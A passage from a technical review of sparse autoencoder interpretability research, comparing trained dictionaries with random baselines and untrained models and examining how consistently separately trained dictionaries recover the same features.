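| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma layer 12: explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
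| Gemma layer 19: explained variance | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Causal editing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama layer 16: explained variance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Causal editing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

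The researchers measured interpretability in a single run. The soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

### Do random dictionaries match trained ones?

According to the abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

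The fully frozen versions also reconstruct far less. With JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma, they explained about 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. Only the soft-frozen version comes close, at 0.79, and its directions are not really random. Training can turn each one up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which is the limit set by a cosine of 0.8. With that much turn, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction, while the nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

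Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent can line up with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out exact alignment, but every latent can still align partially. They also tried stricter limits on how far the latents can turn, and the results show how much the turning matters. The frozen decoder's scores below differ from those above because all the versions below started from directions drawn uniformly at random, while the earlier frozen decoder's directions were drawn to match the correlations in the activations.

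| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (frozen decoder) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18 degrees | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26 degrees | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that probing and editing scores do not depend on learned directions, because the scores hardly change between 37 and 18 degrees. This is convincing for probing, where a completely frozen decoder does as well as any of the restricted versions. It is less convincing for editing, where an 18-degree turn closes three-quarters of the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. The same turn closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance.

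Small turns can have a large effect because many latents are active together. Suppose 160 latents are active with equal values, and each has turned 18 degrees towards the same new direction. Their random parts mostly cancel, leaving a total length of about 12, while their learned parts add up to about 50. Real dictionaries need to represent more than one direction, but the example shows that a dictionary can have learned a good deal even if each latent looks nearly random on its own.

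Freezing the decoder also randomises only part of what the scores measure. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and training could adjust the encoder freely in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder versions. When the encoder was frozen, the latents were mostly hard to interpret.

The editing scores in layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama are close to 0.5 for every version, including the trained SAE, so they are of little use for comparing trained and random versions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore treats layer 12 as the informative case. In that layer, the trained SAE scored 0.22 higher than an edit that does nothing, the frozen encoder 0.14 higher, and the frozen decoder 0.05 higher.

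In statistical tests across the three sites, the trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. Interpretability scores are even noisier. The survey describes an audit by Chanin (2026) that found them too noisy to choose reliably between individual SAEs, so the true difference behind a measured gap of 0.02 could be larger or zero.

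Random dictionaries undermine single-latent probing more clearly than any other measure. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. Enkhbayar used knockoffs to address the same problem one latent at a time. Chanin's audit found a compatible result on synthetic data, where single-feature probes were more than 99% accurate on several dictionaries even though the average cosine similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

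Explained variance separates trained dictionaries from random ones best, but a single high-variance direction can inflate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found language models in which up to 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. In such a model, a random dictionary that captured the dominant direction would appear to reconstruct activations almost perfectly.

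The study's narrower conclusion is therefore better supported than its headline. This conclusion is that good scores on probing and automated interpretability are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. The researchers call their findings a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

### Other dictionaries without training

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones on a more demanding test of control. The task was to change which name GPT-2 small predicted, in sentences such as one where Alice gives a snack to Bob, by editing only a limited number of latents.

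*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check a language model's predictions about clinical trials, has a stricter baseline with no trained encoder or decoder. The baseline multiplies each activation by a random matrix, sets negative values to zero and keeps the 24 largest. Features from an SAE with the same number of active latents were easier to predict from a short concept name than the baseline's. Of the comparisons in this section, this one shows most directly that training the dictionary helps, but it covers only one layer and one specialised kind of text.

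A dictionary can also contain learned structure without SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one from a language model's own weights, without running any text through the model. With 50 latents, probes on this dictionary were as accurate as probes on a trained SAE. With one latent, the SAE was ahead by 0.059 or 0.018, depending on which average the researchers subtracted from the activations. Making the SAE 16 times wider gave it no advantage. The language model's training had shaped these directions, unlike those in a random dictionary, so the result is not evidence against learned features. But it suggests that much of what a probe finds in SAE latents is available without fitting a sparse dictionary to activations.

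### Randomising the language model

Comparing an SAE with a random dictionary doesn't show whether the structure in the activations comes from the text or from what the model learned. To test this, Heap and colleagues changed the language model and trained an ordinary TopK SAE on each version. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 32 latents active per token.

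| Version | Weights of the layers | Vector for each token | Interpretability in the largest model | Range of tokens per latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Learned | Learned | High | Grows in later layers |
| Step 0 | Pythia's initial values | Initial values | Similar to trained | Narrow |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Learned | Similar to trained | Narrow |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random but fixed | Similar to trained | Narrow |
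| Noise control | Learned | New noise at every occurrence | Near chance | Wide |

The re-randomised models have weights drawn from Gaussians that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. This preserves the overall scale of the trained weights, unlike the step 0 model. Accordingly, the re-randomised models were closer to the trained model than the step 0 model on several measures.

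To score interpretability, the researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one from the passages that activated it most. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicted from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomised versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower. Random weights had also scored clearly lower than trained ones in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023.

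Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for the trained and untrained models, which matters more for the question of sparsity than the interpretability scores do. If 32 latents can reconstruct an untrained model's activations about as well as a trained model's, then a good reconstruction from 32 latents is not evidence that the model learned to use few features at a time.

The likely reason is that later layers add to a token's random vector without erasing it, so an SAE can still give the token its own latent. Heap and colleagues show nine latents from the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, and each responded to a single token in the passages shown. One, from layer 12 of the step 0 model, was active on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaching, medical simulators or running shoes. In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responded to several words in phrases about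 economic development.

### What the noise control rules out

The noise control kept the trained model and the SAE's sparsity rule but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Interpretability fell almost to chance. Together with the results from the random models, this suggests that the sparsity rule alone does not produce explainable latents, and that consistent structure in the text can produce them even in an untrained model.

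The noise control's near-chance score is weak evidence about what the sparsity rule can do alone. With fresh noise at every token, the activations carry no information about which words are in the text, so no description of words could predict when a latent is active, however the SAE had organised the activations. The score does confirm that the scoring procedure does not produce high scores for everything. Reconstruction is a better test of the sparsity rule because it does not depend on the text. In many layers, the SAEs reconstructed the noise control's activations much less well than those of the other versions.

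The text does not explain everything either. *VASAE* (2026) tested a dictionary made only of GPT-2 small's token embeddings, with 32 active latents. It reconstructed activations much worse than learned dictionaries of the same size, which explained 96.5% of the variance. The learned dictionaries may do better because activations contain context that no single token carries. A simpler possibility is that a layer moves a token's information to a new direction without adding anything to it.

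### Single-token latents and abstract ones

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, so they also measured how many different tokens activated each one. For a given latent, let pₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its most active passages. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where researchers expect more abstract features, but stayed lower in the randomised models. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents had no connection with particular tokens.

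High entropy alone is therefore not evidence of abstraction. The trained model differed from the randomised ones in having some latents with both high entropy and high interpretability, which responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. In the randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens were generally harder to explain. Averaging the interpretability scores hides this difference because an easily explained single-token latent counts as much as an abstract one.

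Replies to an early version of the study made much the same point. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to explain. The commenter said that an SAE would not learn, for example, a latent that tracks position in the text from a random model. Another participant blamed the evaluation method and offered to bet that features from random models were of much lower quality. Heap and colleagues likewise state that SAEs may well capture information that only trained models have, and that the averages do not show it.

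The evidence for learned features is better in board games, where the important properties are not visible in single tokens. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on models that take chess moves as input and used the latents to reconstruct which pieces stood on which squares. The best SAEs scored 0.85 on a trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the information about the board.

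The chess study also shows how surface cues can mislead. In layer 1 of the trained model, where probes found little information about the board, the SAEs scored 0.52. Excluding pieces still on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01. Likewise, probes on a random model scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, which is related to the move number. Comparable checks are harder in ordinary text because nobody has a complete list of a passage's properties.

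### How random networks treat sparse inputs

Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for sparse-looking activations in untrained models. The input could already be sparse and the random network could preserve that sparsity, or the network could add sparsity of its own.

A single random matrix preserves it. Suppose x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and D is the dictionary. Multiplying by a matrix W gives

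Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary is now WD, but z is the same, so even without learning, the output can be described with exactly as many active terms as the input.

To test how a nonlinear network affects sparsity, the researchers generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on both its inputs and its outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. On the inputs, the SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. The difference was small on the outputs, because both sets could be described sparsely. Much of the apparent sparsity in the outputs therefore did not depend on the inputs being sparse.

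They repeated the test with GloVe vectors, which represent words based on the other words that appear near them in text. These vectors were easier to describe sparsely than Gaussian noise, but the difference was smaller than for the synthetic data. A random MLP again made both the vectors and the noise look sparser. The architecture may therefore produce some of the sparsity, as it may in MLP neurons, but the researchers do not say how much it contributes in a full transformer.

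### Noise with the same correlations

The noise in these toy experiments matched the data only in mean and variance. Like the noise that Deng and colleagues compared with token embeddings, it varied equally in every direction, which makes it a weak baseline.

Gaussian noise has no sparse features, but it can look extremely sparse when judged by reconstruction if a few directions hold most of its variance. When noise in 768 dimensions is described along perpendicular directions with equal variance, the 32 largest coordinates contain about 25% of the total. If ten directions instead hold 90% of the variance and the other 758 share the rest evenly, the 32 largest coordinates contain about 92%.

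Random networks also produce unequal variances, because a random MLP stretches some directions more than others. This may partly explain why even Gaussian noise looked sparser after passing through one.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on GPT-2 small activations and on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. This noise also lacked the correlations of real activations. They fitted the reconstruction error as a power of the width. The exponent was about −0.26 for the activations and −0.04 for the noise, so doubling the width cut the error by about 16% for the activations and 3% for the noise, ignoring any constant part of the error. Wider dictionaries evidently capture something in real activations that unstructured noise lacks. But strong correlations in the activations would leave fewer dimensions to cover,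 which could also make extra latents more useful.

Gao and colleagues also found that some of the error did not seem to go away as the SAE got wider. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, they suggested that this error comes from something denser than ordinary SAE features, possibly Gaussian noise in the activations.

No published test appears to use Gaussian noise with the full covariance of real activations, meaning the variance of every coordinate and the correlation between every pair. The nearest result comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who tested random dictionaries with frozen directions. When they drew the directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, a BatchTopK autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for uniformly random directions. In Llama, the figures were 43% and 27%. Matching the covariance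 therefore raised the explained variance by about 15 percentage points, and full training added another 28 in Gemma and 38 in Llama.

A researcher could easily apply the same idea to the data by estimating the covariance of a model's activations, generating noise with that covariance, training SAEs on the activations and on the noise, and comparing their errors at each L0. If the errors were equal, the low error on real activations would not be evidence of sparse features. A higher error on the noise would mean that the activations have some structure beyond correlations, such as clusters of similar tokens or features that are usually absent. Running the test on an untrained model as well would show how much of that structure depends on training.

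## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

If a language model has its own sparse features, separately trained SAEs should find them even when their random initializations differ. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats this as a minimum requirement. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give about the same dictionary and latent values, apart from the order and sign of the directions. If the runs disagree, most of them cannot have found the true features.

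Agreement between runs proves less, because the runs also share their training text and objective. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent, good runs would each learn one of two incorrect dictionaries that are mirror images of each other.

### Same data, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights.

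Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired them across dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Both figures are well above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the nearest of 32,768 random directions to a given latent would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

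Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had a 58% chance of being absent from any other dictionary, independently of the rest, only about 1% would be absent from all eight. So the disagreement is concentrated in particular latents that almost never appear in another run.

Some of those latents look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

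The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. Very small dictionaries overlap much more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 latents five times and matched 93.3% of the latents on average. A single overlap percentage for SAEs therefore means little without the dictionary size.

### Latents that return and latents that don't

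In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Fairly few had a match in about half the runs.

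Switching off a group of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same region of activation space. They tested this on 32-dimensional synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but they recovered a given direction in the plane only about a quarter of the time, even though the plane was in the data every time.

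In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one run spanned much the same space as those from another. But that space has an effective dimension of roughly 460 out of 768, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%, so the overlap is weaker support than the synthetic result.

More data reduces the disagreement without removing it. The unstable share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion training tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%. They also prove that more data must lead to agreement under certain conditions, but one of these is that all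 the best solutions contain the same directions, which is still in doubt.

The sparsity rule also matters a good deal. These are some of the GPT-2 results from Gerasimov and colleagues:

| Rule | Average active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
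| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that training with an L1 penalty gave more agreement between runs. When several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, an extra penalty can make every run arrive at the same one, whether or not it better reflects the language model. Greater agreement therefore doesn't show that L1 finds truer features.

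When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still got good interpretability scores. So in this setting, training dictionaries on the same text with the same objective was not enough to make them agree. I would give this result more weight than any of the percentages above, with one reservation.

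Reconstructing an untrained network's activations may take far fewer than 64 latents per token. When an SAE has more latents per token than it needs, many different dictionaries work equally well, which could explain some of the collapse.

### One direction, many reconstructions

In several models, Delisle and Tan found that the latents with the most effect on the model's predictions were less likely than others to reappear in another run, though they ought to be the easiest to find again. They ranked latents by how much predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

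The cause is a small number of massive activations, extremely large values that early layers write into a few coordinates on certain tokens. These values draw later layers' attention to those tokens and produce the single high-variance direction that can inflate explained variance.

A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that direction in endless ways. Call it v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. One latent pointing along v can reproduce a vector of length a exactly. So can two latents that point along

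cos θ · v + sin θ · u  and  cos θ · v − sin θ · u

each with the value a / (2 cos θ), because their sideways parts cancel. The error is zero for every choice of u and every θ below 90 degrees. TopK counts active latents and ignores their size, so as long as k allows two, it has no reason to prefer one solution. Each seed ends up with its own set.

This also explains why such latents look important. If cos θ is 0.25, removing both latents leaves a squared error of a², but removing just one leaves 4a², since nothing cancels the remaining latent's sideways part. Ranking latents by the error from removing each one alone therefore puts these arbitrary directions at the top.

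An L1 penalty does distinguish between the solutions, because the two latents' combined value, a / cos θ, is smallest when both point along v. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, and the share of the top 50 latents that were also found in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. In Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, adding the penalty raised the share from 11% to 98%.

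These increases are much larger than the increase across the whole dictionary. In the TopK experiment, sharing across all latents rose only from 45.8% to 57.3%. Among latents with little of the dominant direction in them, it did not rise (46.7% before, 46.3% after). Removing the dominant direction before training also produced high agreement in the top 50 latents, but only 44 to 68% across the dictionary. Massive activations explain why the highest-ranked latents disagree, but most of the disagreement among the other latents has another cause.

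### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes can differ in a more orderly way, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This need not be a problem, since both descriptions are correct at their own level of detail.

Absorption is more troublesome. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". Another latent, specific to "short", activated instead and contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

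The sparsity objective encourages an SAE to fold a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so a correct description needs two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. An SAE that folds the letter into the "short" latent needs only one and reconstructs the activation just as well. Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four features by making one feature appear only when another did. They then found it in every language model SAE they tested, and concluded that changing the SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it.

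### A theory of atomic features

Unstable, splitting and absorbed latents all seem to be evidence against a fixed set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that such a set exists, derive what SAEs of different sizes should then find, and test these predictions.

Their postulate is that a model represents every input x as

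f(x) = A z(x)

where the columns of A are the directions of M atomic features, or atoms, and z(x) gives their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K are non-zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of 2K or fewer atoms nearly cancels out. Otherwise two different sets of K atoms could produce the same vector.

By the first theorem, any dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must use at least K directions for some inputs, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions in total. Any such dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary, with its directions possibly in a different order.

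The proof starts from any K atoms. Inputs that use only those atoms fill a K-dimensional space so thoroughly that no finite collection of lower-dimensional spaces can cover them. A single set of directions from the rival dictionary must therefore span the whole space, which takes at least K directions. If the rival dictionary has the same M and K, its spans match the atoms' spans one for one. When two sets of atoms share only one atom, their spans meet in the line along that atom. The matching spans in the rival dictionary must meet in the same line, so the rival dictionary contains that atom too.

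For a smaller alternative dictionary, the proof links each atom to the directions needed to reconstruct it. If the alternative never requires 2K directions at once, a counting argument shows that every atom can be matched to a different one of its linked directions. This is impossible because there are fewer directions than atoms.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are rich enough, meaning that for every possible set of K atoms, some inputs use only those atoms, in widely varying proportions. Some features surely exclude each other, and a model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, which strictly speaking can never be rich enough when K is two or more. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model. The mathematics is not in question, since Peng and colleagues also provide proofs checked in Lean.

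### Frequent atoms first

A real SAE has too few latents for all the atoms and reconstructs only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most frequent. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

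for some constant C that does not depend on m or M. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the frequent atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

For example, someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save space by using a single word for "sidewalk-tree." But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so separate words work better once the two appear apart often enough.

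In the proof, a dictionary of the m most frequent atoms would have an error of at most a constant times T(m), so a well-trained SAE must also have a small error. If atom i is common compared with that error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most combinations containing i. Each of those combinations then has a matching set of latents. Atom i is the only atom that all these combinations share, so their matching sets share exactly one latent, which recovers i.

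The theorem applies only if the SAE uses the correct K, its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and any two atoms appear separately reasonably often. A third theorem relaxes the last condition for families in which a parent, such as "pet", is active whenever a child, such as "cat" or "dog", is. It guarantees latents that are active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child, though the directions of these latents may differ from those of the atoms.

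The guarantee is numerically weak. If frequency is inversely proportional to the 1.6th power of rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as an unknown constant times m^0.375, where m is the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 23 times the constant. SAEs recovered many more atoms than this in the group's simulations. The theory therefore predicts that some latents will persist as SAEs grow, but not how many.

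### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million texts, with 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the autoencoders grew. As in the seed experiments, they counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7.

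The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. Among the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% did so for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron.

| Latents in the smaller SAE | Gemini: found with a new seed at the same size | Gemini: found in every larger SAE | Nemotron: found in every larger SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
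| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The middle row is the most favourable. In the last row, changing only the seed loses nearly half the Gemini directions, so most of the loss in larger SAEs probably has little to do with size. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-latent SAEs lowered their persistence to 58.7% and 63.6%.

For the second test, the group trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of the texts. Any two SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same mixtures shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%. One mixture contains all the others, but two pairs of mixtures have no dataset in common.

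The third prediction is that large SAEs recover parents and children together. Peng and colleagues looked for single latents that identified the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. Average accuracy at every level of all three hierarchies was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

Some parent latents disappeared in mid-sized dictionaries and reappeared in larger ones. With 512 latents, one latent detected at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the best latent for "a" detected all of the "ah" words but only 24 to 39% of the words in the other groups. With 131,072, it detected at least 93% of every group.

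The group attributes this to the number of latents available to a family. With one latent for pets, cats and dogs, the SAE learns a blend that is active for both animals. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately. But the dip in the middle disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too tight a limit on active latents, and less from dictionary size.

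This conclusion is more optimistic than that of Chanin and colleagues, partly because the two studies make different assumptions about feature strength. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, every feature has a strength of exactly one, so a parent latent can drop to zero whenever the child takes over its share. Peng and colleagues allow a child to be stronger than its parent. The parent latent would then have to go below zero to compensate, which an SAE does not permit. Neither study settles which assumption fits real language models better.

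### From persistence to sparsity

The theorems show that sparse atoms imply persistence. The tests confirm persistence, but other kinds of structure could also produce it. For example, texts might form clusters by subject, with many small differences inside each cluster. SAEs of every size might then find the big clusters, even if no text were a sum of a few atoms.

Principal components are a poor guide to how much agreement to expect from such data. When two components have similar variance, a slight change in the texts can rotate them into each other, so they often fail to match for reasons unrelated to sparsity. Matching clusters across the mixtures would have been a stricter comparison. The group fit clusters to the full data but used them only to compare how common clusters and latents were.

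The link with frequency is better evidence for the theory. In SAEs with at least 16,384 latents, a latent's frequency predicted whether it would persist, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. But frequent patterns supply more training examples, so almost any method estimates them more reliably.

The choice of sparsity also poses a problem for the theory. If K is a fixed property of a model, SAEs with 32, 64 and 128 active latents cannot all have the right value. The simulations suggest that the exact value is not critical, but they all used data with eight active atoms out of thousands, so they do not show how much persistence dense data would produce.

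The study also did not include an untrained embedding model. The study's texts came from datasets used to fine-tune the Nemotron model. Embedding models learn to place related texts close together, so latents for jazz or cheese could recur because those subjects are common in the texts. The latents would then be real properties of the embeddings, but they would not show that a language model computes with a few atoms at a time.

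Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. It may be a harder test, because the recovery principle requires any two atoms to appear apart reasonably often, and a direction active on nearly every token violates that condition.

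## Dense and continuous signals inside a sparse dictionary

SAEs trained on the residual stream learn some directions that are active on a large share of tokens, although their training discourages this. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They studied Gemma Scope, a collection of open JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Their figures imply that about 100 of the 16,384 latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B are dense. These latents make up 0.6% of the dictionary, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

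The training objective alone could explain a low firing rate but not a high one, because it discourages frequent firing. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the loss rises by the same amount each time a latent is active, so a latent active on 30% of tokens adds 300 times as much penalty as one active on 0.1%. A latent can therefore stay dense only if it improves reconstruction on a large share of tokens. TopK has no penalty per latent, but a dense latent must compete with thousands of others for one of the k places on many tokens.

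That explanation could still be something uninteresting, such as a high-variance direction that the language model never uses. Some researchers have treated dense latents as a defect and added penalties to remove them. These penalties make the dictionary sparser but don't change the language model's activations.

### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found its dense latents, and removed from every activation the subspace those latents span. Then they trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have learned a new set. It learned almost no dense latents, whether it had 16,384 or 32,768 latents in total.

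As a control, they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents. The autoencoder trained on the resulting activations still learned many dense latents, so removing an arbitrary set of directions doesn't prevent them. Longer training didn't remove them either. Their number leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

The control matches the number of latents but probably not the variance they carry, because a direction active on a third of tokens usually carries more than one active on a thousandth. Removing an equal amount of variance would have been a stricter control. The experiment also did not include an untrained language model, so the dense directions could reflect the text or the architecture as well as learning. Still, the experiment is good evidence that these directions exist in the activations before anyone fits a dictionary.

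### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues scored each latent i by

sᵢ = max over j of cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

The score is close to 1 when another latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. It would also be close to 1 for two near-identical latents, but none were found. Most latents with a firing rate above 30% scored more than 0.9, and the same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders.

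The pairs exist because latent values cannot be negative. A quantity that can be positive or negative lies along a single line in activation space but needs two latents, one for each sign.

Firing rates therefore understate how dense such a quantity is. If it is present on every token and symmetric around zero, each latent can be active on at most half of the tokens, and a threshold lowers the rate further. For a Gaussian quantity, each latent is active on 16% of tokens with a threshold of one standard deviation, and on 9.7% with a threshold of 1.3 standard deviations. At the higher threshold, neither latent counts as dense, even though the quantity is present on every token.

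### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes, using automatic tests with cut-offs that they chose.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test for membership | Intervention on the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size | None |
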